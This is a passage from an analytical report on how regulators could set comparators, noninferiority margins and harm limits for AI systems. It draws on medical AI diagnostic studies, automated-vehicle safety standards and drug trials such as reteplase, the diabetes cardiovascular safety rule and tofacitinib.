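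The same paper shows how a different comparator changes the claim. On its own, OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of the cases right and ordered tests costing an average of $7,850 per case. In one cost-saving setup, Microsoft's system used the same model and got 79.9% right, with tests costing about $2,400 per case. The system was 60 points more accurate than the physicians, but hardly more accurate than a model anyone could already use, though much cheaper. Someone deciding whether to buy it would need to know both comparisons.

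Neither version of the study measured whether real patients got better. Microsoft plans a hospital study, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore's *L’AI di Microsoft supera i medici nei test. Quanto manca alla corsia?* (2026) lists patient safety and a comparison with specialists among the things still to check. In April 2026 another team, based at Harvard and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, tested an OpenAI model on several tasks, including actual emergency department cases. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). This result makes it harder to argue that AI does well only on teaching cases.

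For approval in clinics without specialists, the most useful next trial would randomly assign generalists to work with or without MAI-DxO and follow all their patients. Microsoft should have to test it against specialists before selling it as a replacement for them. Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should be compared with individual physicians or whole hospital teams. For the hardest cases, a team is the fairer comparison, because hospitals that have such teams use them to treat these patients.

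### Measuring people fairly

A human baseline is the score that people get on the test an AI has to pass. Researchers can get the baseline wrong even after choosing the right kind of person, and most of the mistakes make the AI look better.

Sample size includes both the number of cases and the number of people tested on them. The 21 physicians in the earlier Microsoft study produced 764 diagnoses, all from the same 56 cases. The average physician was right about 20% of the time and the best 41%, so a different group of physicians could have produced quite a different baseline.

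Adding cases does not make up for having too few people. Suppose radiologists' true detection rates typically differ from the average by about 8 points. With four radiologists, chance differences in who took part could shift the baseline by about 8 points either way, however many scans each of them read. With 25 radiologists, the shift would be about 3 points. A trial with a 5-point margin and four radiologists is therefore close to useless, unless the developer claims only that its program matches those four people.

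The AI and the people should also be tested on the same cases. Nori and colleagues scored the AI on all 304 cases but the physicians on only the 56 most recent. This mismatch did not favour the AI, which tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, but regulators should not have to count on that happening in other studies.

Experts need current practice at the task as well as a qualification. A cardiologist who last read a chest scan ten years ago is not a fair baseline for a program that reads chest scans. Participants also need enough time and a reason to try. Nori and colleagues asked their physicians to finish as many cases as they could, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A doctor with a puzzling hospital patient can think about the case for days and knows that a wrong answer could harm the patient. Researchers could pay participants partly for correct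 answers and let them take as long as they would at work.

Equal access to tools is harder to define, because people and programs use different ones. A reasonable rule is to give both sides the same information about the patient and let practitioners use their usual tools. If the answers to the test cases are online, researchers can write new cases or use unpublished ones instead of banning searches. Nori and colleagues barred AI tools to measure the physicians' own ability. That is a legitimate research question, but a regulator wants to know what care patients would get without the new product, and that care increasingly comes from doctors who have already consulted a chatbot.

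Good baselines are not prohibitively expensive. The 764 diagnoses took physicians about 150 hours in total. Three times as many physicians would have needed about 450 hours, which a company that wants to sell diagnostic software to hospitals can afford.

### Average drivers and careful ones

Regulators of automated vehicles have had to decide which human drivers to compare the vehicles with. Average crash rates include drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If such drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else, an automated vehicle that matches the average would still crash 45% more often per mile than an attentive driver.

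British law uses the higher standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. The wording is close to the test for careless driving that courts already apply to people.

Engineers need a more exact benchmark. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a model of a competent and careful driver for certain motorway emergencies. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after recognising the danger. Engineers can calculate which collisions this driver would avoid and expect the automated system to avoid them too.

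The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles uses both careful drivers and drivers in general as standards. Manufacturers propose their own safety criteria and, where data exist, must take account of accident records, carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art. The regulation also suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on current accident data, which cover drivers of every kind.

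Most real-world crash comparisons use average drivers because police and insurers record crashes without knowing how careful each driver usually is. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, mostly employees of the driverless taxi company Waymo, published such a comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same cities, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because such crashes are rare.

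In the invented example above, attentive drivers crash 31% less often than average. Waymo's advantage is much bigger, so its cars would probably beat attentive drivers too, at least on the city streets where they operate. The vehicle can also distort the comparison, since Waymo's cars are new and many human drivers' cars are old. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. They found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

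Researchers can compare a system directly with a careful driver only in simulation. In 2022 Waymo's researchers reconstructed a small set of fatal crashes and replaced one of the drivers with a model of a sober driver who always watches the road. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. This gap is far smaller than in the comparisons with average drivers, and with so few crashes it could be luck.

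## Setting the margin for lost performance

Once a regulator has chosen a comparator, it has to decide how much worse the new product may be. Drug regulators do this in two steps. They first estimate the comparator's benefit (M1), mostly from statistics. They then decide, mostly by judgement, how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose (M2).

### The reteplase case

Reteplase dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. The company compared it with an older drug, streptokinase, but did not include a placebo group, so the trial could not measure how much streptokinase itself helped patients.

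The FDA worked out M1 from older placebo-controlled trials. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988), known as ISIS-2, was one of the largest, with 17,187 patients at 417 hospitals. Across all the available trials, streptokinase cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. The FDA set M1 at 2.1 points, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, because the true benefit could easily be smaller than 2.6.

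The FDA then decided, on clinical grounds, that a new drug of this kind should keep at least half of the benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points, half of 2.1. If streptokinase saves at least 21 patients in every 1,000, and reteplase saves at most 10.5 fewer, reteplase must save at least 10.5.

The new trial, INJECT, randomised 6,010 patients. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *International Joint Efficacy Comparison of Thrombolytics* (2010), 9.02% of the reteplase group and 9.53% of the streptokinase group died within 35 days. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 1.74 points in reteplase's favour to 0.73 points against it. Reteplase passed because 0.73 is below the margin of 1.05. A 90% interval gives an unacceptable drug a 5% chance of passing, twice the usual risk. However, the upper end of a 95% interval would have been about 0.97, so reteplase would narrowly have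 passed that test too.

For later clot-dissolving drugs, the FDA used ratios instead of percentage points because deaths from heart attacks were falling, and a drug can't keep saving 21 patients per 1,000 if far fewer would die without it. When the FDA reviewed tenecteplase, the evidence showed that its comparator, alteplase, cut the risk of death by at least 22%. Tenecteplase had to cut it by at least half as much, or 11%, so its death rate could be at most 1.14 times alteplase's (0.89 divided by 0.78). The trial put the upper limit for this ratio at 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

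The choice of scale matters for AI as well, because a margin that suits a mediocre comparator may be far too generous for an excellent one. If the current program finds 80% of cancers, a loss of 3 percentage points raises the number missed from 20 to 23 in every 100, an increase of 15%. If the current program finds 95%, the same loss raises the number missed from 5 to 8, an increase of 60%.

### Combining old and new evidence

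Suppose an approved AI reading aid raises radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they find, from 70% to 80%. The 95% interval for this 10-point gain runs from 6 to 14 points, so M1 is 6 points. If the regulator wants a rival aid to keep at least half of M1, M2 is 3 points. The rival's developer must show that radiologists' sensitivity with its product is less than 3 percentage points below their sensitivity with the approved aid.

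Better evidence about the old aid would have made this easier. If the earlier trials had included four times as many cases and found the same average gain, the interval would have run from 8 to 12, giving an M1 of 8 and an M2 of 4.

This is the fixed-margin method, also called the 95%-95% method because it uses one 95% interval for the old evidence and another for the new trial. The alternative, the synthesis method, adds the old and new results together and calculates a single interval for the new product's benefit over no treatment. Both give the same best estimate but allow differently for chance. Write SE(H) for the standard error of the historical evidence, meaning the typical size of its chance error, and SE(N) for that of the new trial. The standard error for the combined result is then:

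- Fixed margin: SE(H) + SE(N)
- Synthesis: √(SE(H)² + SE(N)²)

The fixed-margin method always makes a larger allowance for chance error than the synthesis method. It in effect assumes that the old trials overstated the comparator's performance and that the new trial also overstated the new product's. The synthesis method takes into account that chance errors in separate trials often partly cancel out.

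In the example, SE(H) is about 2.0 points. Suppose the new trial includes 934 cancers in each group, which makes SE(N) about 1.9, and the share of cancers radiologists find is 3 points lower with the new aid than with the old one. The best estimate of the new aid's benefit over no aid is then 10 − 3 = 7 points. The synthesis interval, about 1.6 to 12.4, excludes zero and so shows some benefit, but the fixed-margin interval, about −0.6 to 14.6, includes zero and does not.

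When the two standard errors are equal, the fixed-margin method makes the combined standard error 41% larger. If the comparator still works as well as it did in the old trials (the constancy assumption), a product with no benefit would then pass about 0.3% of the time instead of 2.5%. The FDA treats this caution as an allowance for small departures from that assumption. The EMA warns that the size of the allowance is unknown until the new trial is over, and that it may be too small.

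The two methods gave different results for Xeloda, a chemotherapy tablet that the FDA compared with an older drug combination for bowel cancer. Under the fixed-margin method, one of two trials could not show that Xeloda had any effect on survival. Under the synthesis method, the same trial showed that Xeloda lost no more than 90% of the older treatment's benefit, and the other trial showed a loss of no more than 39%. The FDA relaxed its requirement to keep half of the older treatment's benefit because there were two trials. It also considered that more tumours had shrunk on Xeloda and that the drug was chemically very similar to part of the older combination.

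The FDA generally wants the fixed-margin method for M1 but accepts the synthesis method for M2. The EMA is stricter about M2. A developer using synthesis specifies only the fraction of the benefit to keep, not a margin in percentage points, so doctors cannot judge in advance whether the loss is acceptable. For AI, a fixed margin seems the better default because it gives hospitals and patients a concrete loss to debate, such as 3 more missed cancers in every 100. Few of them could debate a fraction of an effect that has not yet been estimated.

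### How many cases the developer needs

A trial needs more cases when the margin is narrower. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* sets out the usual formula for comparing two proportions in equal randomised groups. If C and T are the true sensitivities with the comparator and the test product, and M is the margin, the number of diseased cases in each group is:

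n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [C(1 − C) + T(1 − T)] ÷ (M − (C − T))²

Here z₁ depends on the accepted risk of passing a bad product and is 1.96 for a one-sided risk of 2.5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance that a good product passes, and is 1.28 for 90% power. If both aids have a sensitivity of 80%, the expression in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. A margin of 6 points requires about 10.5 × 0.32 ÷ 0.06², or 934 cancers in each group. Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 3,740.

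The true difference between the products matters too, as Schumi and Wittes point out. The table gives the number of cancers needed in each group when the comparator's sensitivity is 80%.

| True sensitivity with the new aid | Margin of 6 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | about 670 | about 2,060 |
| 80% | 934 | about 3,740 |
| 79% | about 1,370 | about 8,560 |

A product slightly better than the old one can therefore be proved noninferior with about a quarter of the cases needed for one slightly worse. Developers will be tempted to assume their product is slightly better and plan for the top row. If it turns out to be no better than the old one, a trial with 2,060 cancers in each group will fail about a third of the time.

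With 5 cancers in every 1,000 people screened, a live trial with 3,740 cancers in each group would need about 750,000 people per group, so most developers would use stored scans. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) recommends testing the comparator on the same patients as the new device, so that neither gets easier cases by luck. If the results with the two aids differed on only 10% of cancers, about 1,170 cancers in total would be enough for a 3-point margin. This calculation assumes that every cancer comes from a different patient and leaves out differences between radiologists. Several scans from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients, a problem that *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) addresses for AI models.

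A regulator should set the error rates as well as the margin. The manual for *artbin*, a program for calculating sample sizes, includes an example with 90% success in both groups and a 5-point margin. It needs 457 people per group, but with a 5% risk of passing a bad product and only 80% power. With a 2.5% risk and 90% power, the formula above gives about 760 per group.

### Why "keep half" is not enough

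A margin set as a percentage of the current method's benefit can be absurdly large. Suppose radiologists find 80% of cancers while calling back 10% of the people they screen. Calling back 10% of people at random would find about 10% of cancers, so the radiologists' skill adds about 70 percentage points. An AI system required to preserve only half of that gain could miss 35 more cancers in every 100 than the radiologists it replaced.

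The EMA likewise says that a large loss is not acceptable just because the comparator drug has a large effect. It therefore wants developers to relate the margin to outcomes that matter to patients, and to refer to earlier trials in the same field where doctors judged whether a difference of a particular size was important.

In a screening program that sees 10,000 cancers a year, a margin of 3 percentage points could mean up to 300 more missed cancers each year. That might be tolerable in return for some other benefit if most of them would be found a few months later and still be curable. But if the delay made one in ten of them fatal, the margin would allow up to 30 more deaths a year. The regulator needs an estimate like this to judge whether 3 points is reasonable. A program that looks for bleeding in the brain might need a much tighter margin, because a patient sent home with a bleed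 may not be diagnosed in time for treatment.

Sometimes M1 limits M2 instead. If the old aid improves sensitivity by only 1 point, the margin can't be 2 points, even if doctors think losing 2 points would hardly matter.

Some of the industry critics who called M2 subjective wanted to drop it. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, argued in comments on the FDA's earlier draft that ruling out M1 should be enough, because that matches what a placebo-controlled trial has to prove. That is reasonable when the only question is whether a drug works. But if a hospital replaced the approved reading aid with one that had only ruled out M1, its radiologists could lose nearly all of the help they now get. Someone has to decide whether that loss is acceptable, and dropping M2 would only leave the decision unstated.

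### Margins chosen because they are affordable

Investigators often choose a margin partly based on how many patients they can recruit. The FDA says keeping half of the benefit has become standard in large heart trials partly because demanding more would usually make the trials too big to run, even where a tighter margin might be clinically reasonable. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* covers 114 trials. Among those that set the margin as a difference in percentages, the median margin was 8 percentage points and the range was 0.5 to 37.

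The EMA rejects this practice. It says that if no feasible trial could rule out an important loss, investigators should admit that they cannot prove noninferiority to the expected standard, rather than pick an arbitrary margin that they can achieve. The draft's reasoning is sound, because the number of patients a company can recruit does not affect how much harm a missed diagnosis does. A developer that can only afford a trial with 934 cancers in each group might ask for a margin of 6 points instead of 3, but the smaller trial would not make its product any safer.

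Recent AI research shows how loosely people choose margins. Two papers use the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case as higher risk than a randomly chosen negative one.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) sets a margin of 0.005 because that figure is below any difference likely to matter, about a tenth of the effect the study was investigating, and about as large as the random variation between training runs. Only the first of these reasons concerns consequences. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes using standardised records to detect risky AI outputs, sets a margin ten times as wide, at 0.05. It argues that studies of diagnostic accuracy use margins of this size and that a tighter one would need many more cases, though the EMA would not accept the need for more cases as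 a reason.

*CrownGen* (2025), a study of AI-designed dental crowns, based its margin on those used in other dental trials. These trials commonly allow differences of 10 to 15 points, and *CrownGen* used a more cautious 5. However, a borrowed margin is only as good as the reasoning behind the original.

### Faster or cheaper AI

Developers often want to replace an existing model with one that is slightly less accurate but has another advantage. *Beyond Point Estimates* gives simpler implementation, easier interpretation and lower cost as examples. Drug regulators disagree on whether such an advantage justifies a wider margin.

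The FDA may accept a wider M2 if a drug has fewer serious side effects than existing ones, or another advantage that warrants it. The EMA does not let a company plan a wider margin based on advantages it only assumes. The company can instead prove first that its drug works, then that it has the claimed advantage over the comparator. Regulators can then weigh a modest loss of effectiveness against that advantage when they decide on approval. The agencies may differ less in practice, since the FDA also refers to advantages that a drug has been "shown" to have.

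The European approach seems better for AI because speed and cost are easy to measure, so developers have little excuse for assuming them. Suppose a program reads a scan for a suspected stroke in ten seconds and a radiologist takes ten minutes. Those minutes could save brain tissue, but only if the patient gets treatment sooner. If the patient then waits an hour for a specialist, the faster reading has almost no benefit. The developer should therefore measure the time to treatment instead of the time to a result.

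When a hospital switches to a cheaper AI, it keeps the savings while the patient bears the risk of a missed cancer. The vendor may also raise its price later. Still, the savings can benefit patients if the hospital uses them to treat more people. A screening service that found 77% of cancers instead of 80%, but could afford to screen 10% more people, would find about 85 cancers for every 80 it finds now. A regulator could count this in the developer's favour if the service had committed to the extra screening, since patients would otherwise just get a slightly worse test.

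### Sensitivity, specificity and subgroups

If the regulator tests only sensitivity, a developer could easily pass by lowering the program's alarm threshold. The regulator therefore needs a separate margin for specificity, the share of healthy people whom the program correctly clears.

The two margins need not be the same size. In a population where very few people have cancer, a drop in specificity from 95% to 90% would double false alarms from about 5,000 to about 10,000 per 100,000 people screened, which could overwhelm a clinic. A single margin makes even less sense where the current program is nearly perfect on one measure and mediocre on another. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) raises this difficulty for a device that uses computer vision to estimate several blood counts at once.

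Developers could combine the measures into one score, such as the AUROC, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this makes it harder for outsiders to see which errors the developer has given priority. With separate margins, a product has to pass every test, so a good product is more likely to fail. A product with a 90% chance of passing on sensitivity and an independent 90% chance of passing on specificity has only an 81% chance of passing both. A developer can make up for this with a larger trial. Raising the chance of passing on sensitivity from 90% to 95%, with a 3-point margin, would take about 4,620 cancers in each group instead of 3,740.

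Averages can also hide a serious loss for a minority of patients. If sensitivity falls by 1 point for 90% of patients and by 11 points for the other 10%, the average loss is only 2 points, and the product could pass under a margin that allows a 3-point loss.

Testing every subgroup against the same margin would prevent this, but the trial would become unmanageably large. Five subgroups would need 3,740 cancers each, or 18,700 in each arm. Even at that size, a product with a 90% chance of passing in each subgroup would pass in all five only 59% of the time. A regulator could instead require the 3-point margin overall and a 6-point margin in subgroups where it has a specific reason to expect worse performance, such as patients with darker skin for a program that checks moles. It would have to admit that the wider margin protects those patients less well. For the remaining subgroups, the developer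 could report results with confidence intervals, so that hospitals can see where the evidence is limited.

### Who should set the margin

Investigators, companies and regulators normally choose the margins for drug trials, even though international guidance says that patients should find them acceptable. Morlock, Rose and Powers (2023) surveyed 401 American adults for *Perspectives of US Adults on Antimicrobial Trials With Noninferiority Designs*. About 51% said they would refuse to join a trial that allowed a new antimicrobial to be 10% less effective than existing ones, and 81% thought it important to know whether a trial had a noninferiority design. Regulators have allowed margins of 10% for such drugs, and up to 20% in recent studies.

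Doctors may tolerate a larger loss of effectiveness than patients do. *Noninferiority Margin Size and Acceptance of Trial Results* surveyed children's doctors using mock reports of trials in which a shorter treatment was noninferior on deaths. Nearly half of those who saw a 20% margin were willing to accept the shorter treatment. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't prove that doctors care less about lost effectiveness than patients do, but they suggest that a committee of only doctors could choose a margin many patients would reject.

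*Superiority and non-inferiority* proposes asking both groups for the smallest difference they would consider important, and using that as the margin. This is logical, since any smaller loss is by definition unimportant. The EMA wants a smaller margin, and its caution is justified because people disagree about what is important, and a margin based on the average answer would be too large for many of them.

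Under the EU AI Act, the provider in effect chooses what counts as accurate enough, even though it gains from a lenient standard. Regulators would do better to publish a default margin for each common use, after consulting the people errors would affect and the professionals who deal with the consequences. For a system that screens benefit claims, they would consult both claimants and officials. A developer could argue for a different margin, but only before seeing any results. The FDA already lets companies reuse a margin from an earlier trial of the same use if the evidence behind it is still relevant.

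Regulators would have to learn how to ask patients how much lost performance they would accept. ICH E22, an international draft guideline on patient preference studies, came out in November 2025. European groups questioned how researchers could adapt a study from one region to another (Eglovitch, 2026, *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies*). The same doubt applies to AI, because people who can easily get a second scan may accept a larger loss than people who live hours from the nearest hospital.

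The regulator should also decide in advance how to handle near misses. The FDA allows some flexibility on M2. For example, if a developer had to rule out a loss of 50% of the benefit but could rule out only a loss of 52%, the agency might still approve the drug. It is much less willing to excuse a failure to rule out M1, because then the developer has not shown that the drug works at all.

### When nobody has tested the comparator against nothing

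Many AI tools and working practices came into use without a trial that compared them with doing nothing, so the regulator has no obvious M1. For drugs, the FDA suggests several solutions, one of which applies when the comparator has beaten another active treatment. The difference between the two can then serve as a cautious estimate of M1. The FDA did this for Xeloda, using trials that showed how much one part of the older combination added to the other. Similarly, if an approved reading aid beat an earlier aid by 4 to 8 points, a regulator could set M1 at 4, as long as the earlier aid did not make radiologists worse.

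Older records can also support a margin when the treatment's effect is very large. No placebo-controlled trials exist for antibiotics against bacterial pneumonia, but in one study from the 1930s and early 1940s, 41% of untreated patients died, compared with 17% of those given early antibacterial drugs. Despite the age and weaknesses of the evidence, the FDA considers a margin of about 10 percentage points in death rates valid for new pneumonia trials. It would also consider setting a margin if 10–20% of patients recovered without treatment and 70–80% with it. It would not accept a 15-point margin based on old cure rates of 40% without treatment and 55% with it, because a different definition of the disease or better nursing could explain a gap that small.

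By this reasoning, a regulator could rely on records to assess an alarm that detects dangerous heart rhythms overnight on a ward where nobody would otherwise be watching. Records would not be enough for a program that seems to raise radiologists' sensitivity from 75% to 80%, because the improvement may be due to a better scanner the hospital bought in the same period.

AI developers can usually measure the old aid's benefit directly by having radiologists read stored scans with and without it, which is better than relying on old records. If sensitivity is 70% without the aid and 80% with it, about 890 cancers in each group would give an interval of 6 to 14 points, the same as in the example above. If the old aid has no measurable benefit, a rival has no benefit to preserve, so the rival's developer would have to show that radiologists do better with the new product than with no aid.

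## Ruling out an unacceptable increase in harm

A margin for lost performance limits how much benefit patients may give up, but a product can keep all that benefit and still injure people in a new way. Suppose an AI system sets insulin doses in a hospital and keeps average blood sugar as steady as nurses do, but orders ten times too much insulin in one of every 1,000 doses. A trial with 900 doses might include one such overdose or none, and the system would pass.

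Regulators therefore need a separate comparison for harm, and they have less to guide them in setting its margin. For effectiveness, past trials supply M1, and the margin can't exceed it. Harm has no such ceiling, so someone has to decide how much extra risk is tolerable. The FDA left safety out of its 2016 guidance. The EMA includes it in the 2025 draft and tells companies to justify the margin clinically, for example as "an acceptable increase in risk", usually compared with the best available treatment. The EMA doesn't suggest a number, but the FDA once suggested one for diabetes drugs.

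### The diabetes rule

The FDA approves drugs for type 2 diabetes if they lower haemoglobin A1c, a blood measure that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Lower blood sugar protects the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but it is a poor predictor of heart attacks and strokes, which cause most deaths among people with the disease.

An FDA (2018) background document for its advisers describes several treatments that had already caused alarm. In a trial published in 1970, patients on tolbutamide died of cardiovascular disease at about two and a half times the rate of patients on diet alone. In trials of muraglitazar, which the FDA never approved, 1.47% of patients died or had a heart attack or stroke, against 0.67% of the comparison group. In May 2007, a pooled analysis of 42 trials linked rosiglitazone, on sale since 1999, to 43% higher odds of a heart attack. The 95%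 confidence interval ran from 3% to 98%, according to *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety* (Turner, 2020).

Advisers voted 22 to 1 to keep rosiglitazone on the market. A year later, another panel asked for better evidence on all new diabetes drugs, and most of its members thought companies should rule out a risk ratio somewhere between 1.2 and 1.4. The rule that followed, in the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), had two steps. Both used the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of cardiovascular events on the new drug to those on the comparator:

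- Before approval, the upper end had to be below 1.8.
- If it was still above 1.3, the company could sell the drug but generally had to run a further trial to bring it below 1.3.

The FDA also warned that a measured ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of its confidence interval stayed below 1.8. It asked companies to enrol older and sicker patients, who have more heart attacks and are likely to take the drug once it is on sale. An independent committee had to decide which events counted, without knowing who had received which drug.

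### How many events the test needs

Most of the resulting trials reported a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups. Its precision depends almost entirely on the number of events, so a huge trial in which hardly anyone has a heart attack says little about heart attacks. If the groups are equal in size and the drug is harmless, the total number of events needed for a 90% chance of passing is:

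d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln M)²

Here M is the limit on the ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. The figures below come from FDA slides for a 2018 meeting, which open with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018). They are based on the assumption that 3% of patients have an event each year.

| Ratio to rule out | Events needed | Patient-years needed | Highest measured ratio that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
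| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 8,533 | 1.17 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 | 1.11 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 | 1.04 |

Lowering the limit from 1.8 to 1.3 takes five times as many events, and ruling out a 10% increase takes 38 times as many as the 1.8 limit does. The two-step rule let a company start selling after the smaller trial and finish the larger one later. Patients got earlier access but with more uncertainty about harm, because 1.8 was a much looser limit than the panel had wanted.

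### What the trials found

Before the rule, the FDA had very little evidence about cardiovascular risk. The original applications for saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin contained 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events. Later trials of the same drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621.

By October 2018, companies had completed trials of eight diabetes drugs in about 72,000 patients, and none of the drugs had increased overall cardiovascular risk. In the saxagliptin trial, 7.4% of patients had a cardiovascular event, the same share as on placebo, and the confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.89 to 1.12. Some drugs protected the heart. In the empagliflozin trial, 3.7% of patients on the drug died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo. In 2016, empagliflozin became the first type 2 diabetes drug that the FDA approved for preventing such deaths.

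The trials also found harms that smaller trials had missed and that the rule had not named. Heart failure put 3.5% of patients on saxagliptin in hospital, compared with 2.8% of those on placebo. Complications of diabetic eye disease affected 50 patients on semaglutide and 29 in a placebo group of the same size. Patients on canagliflozin had more amputations than those on placebo. An AI trial should likewise record every serious error, including kinds nobody predicted, though with enough categories of error, a few will look alarming by chance.

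In 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk, even if its earlier trials had raised no concern. They voted 10 to 9 in favour. BioCentury's *FDA panel backs shifting diabetes CV safety studies to premarket* (2018) attributes the split to a confusing question. All the members wanted changes, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Most wanted to replace the two steps, and many favoured a single limit before approval, such as 1.5.

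In a new draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the FDA withdrew the old rule and no longer required every drug to rule out a set risk ratio. It asked instead for at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, with 1,500 patients taking it for a year or more and 500 for two years. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have heart disease or chronic kidney disease. A company might still have to rule out a particular level of risk, but only if a specific concern arose.

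This approach is cheaper but less sensitive. Suppose 1% of patients have an event each year, and the comparison group also contributes 4,000 patient-years. The trials would record about 80 events. A harmless drug would then have about a 75% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, but only about a 20% chance of ruling out 1.3.

### Was the rule worth its cost?

The strongest argument against the rule is that trials involving 72,000 patients did not find the harm it was designed to catch. The original alarm was probably false too. The FDA restricted rosiglitazone in 2010, lifted those restrictions in 2013 after researchers re-examined an earlier trial, and dropped the remaining special controls in 2015. Turner infers that the agency no longer believed the 2007 analysis, though he is not neutral, because he testified against that analysis at the time. Some of the 2018 advisers also said that the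 trials concentrated on high-risk patients and on heart attacks and strokes, at the expense of heart failure and kidney disease.

Yet the same advisers called the rule "incredibly impactful". Doctors learned that some diabetes drugs prevent cardiovascular deaths, which trials of blood sugar would probably have revealed much later, if at all. Eight harmless drugs are also too few to show that harmful ones are rare. If 30% of new diabetes drugs raised cardiovascular risk, eight in a row would still be harmless about 6% of the time. Companies may also have abandoned risky drugs early because they expected them to fail, and no one knows how many.

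The rule seems to have been worthwhile on balance, mainly because of what doctors learned about benefits and unexpected harms. The case for applying it to every new drug weakened as the results came in. A regulator that adopts a similar rule for AI should set a date for reviewing it, perhaps after three years instead of ten.

### A drug that failed

Tofacitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, failed a test of this kind. After approving it, the FDA required a trial comparing it with TNF inhibitors, an older class of arthritis drugs. According to MDedge (2022), the trial, ORAL Surveillance, followed 4,362 patients for a median of four years. The patients were all aged 50 or over and had at least one additional cardiovascular risk factor.

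The limit was again 1.8. The American College of Cardiology's *Oral Rheumatoid Arthritis Trial* (2022) reports that 3.4% of patients on tofacitinib had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 2.5% on the older drugs. The hazard ratio was 1.33, but the drug failed the test because the confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 1.94, and its upper end was above the limit.

An ordinary significance test would have found no significant difference here, because the interval includes 1. Failing the noninferiority test doesn't prove that tofacitinib causes heart attacks. The evidence on cancer is stronger, because that ratio was 1.48 and its interval, from 1.04 to 2.09, lies above 1.

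Patients need absolute risks as well as ratios to judge how much danger they face. medwireNews reports one extra cardiovascular event for every 567 years of treatment at the lower dose and every 319 years at the higher one. At either dose, there was one extra cancer for about every 275 years of treatment. Someone with severe arthritis might accept those risks, especially if other drugs had not worked.

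### Counting serious errors by AI

For AI, the regulator first has to define the event. On a telephone triage line, a serious error might be telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home. Suppose nurses make one serious error in every 1,000 calls, and the regulator will accept at most 0.5 more per 1,000 from an AI system. If the AI is as safe as the nurses, the developer needs about 84,000 calls in each group, with only about 84 serious errors per group, for a 90% chance of passing.

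A limit of 1.5 times the nurses' error rate sounds the same, but testing it would take about 128,000 calls per group because the limit depends on the nurses' true rate, which the trial must also estimate. An absolute limit therefore takes fewer calls to test, and it is also easier to explain to the public. But like a performance margin in percentage points, it can be too generous. If the nurses made only 0.2 serious errors per 1,000 calls, an extra 0.5 would more than triple the rate.

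Developers can reduce these numbers by running recorded calls through the AI and comparing its advice with what the nurses said. If half of the AI's serious errors and half of the nurses' fell on the same calls, about 42,000 recordings would be enough. Developers can also concentrate on dangerous calls, as the FDA did with high-risk patients. If nurses make ten serious errors per 1,000 calls about chest pain, ruling out five more per 1,000 takes only about 8,300 calls per group. However, a trial limited to chest pain would miss an AI that handles those calls well but tells parents not to worry about a rash that turns out to be meningitis.

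Finding the errors may cost more than running the calls. Before 2008, the FDA relied on individual investigators to report heart problems, and they did so inconsistently. An AI developer has a similar problem if its own staff decide which answers were dangerous. Independent clinicians should judge the advice without knowing whether it came from a nurse or the AI. Hospital records should also help them find callers who became seriously ill after the nurse or the AI told them to stay at home.

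### When no failures turn up

A developer may test a system and find no serious failures. If the system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. With the stricter 2.5% risk of error that drug regulators use, the bound is about 3.7/n. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

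An AI that makes no serious errors in 1,000 calls could still have a true rate of three serious errors per 1,000, three times the nurses' rate in the example.

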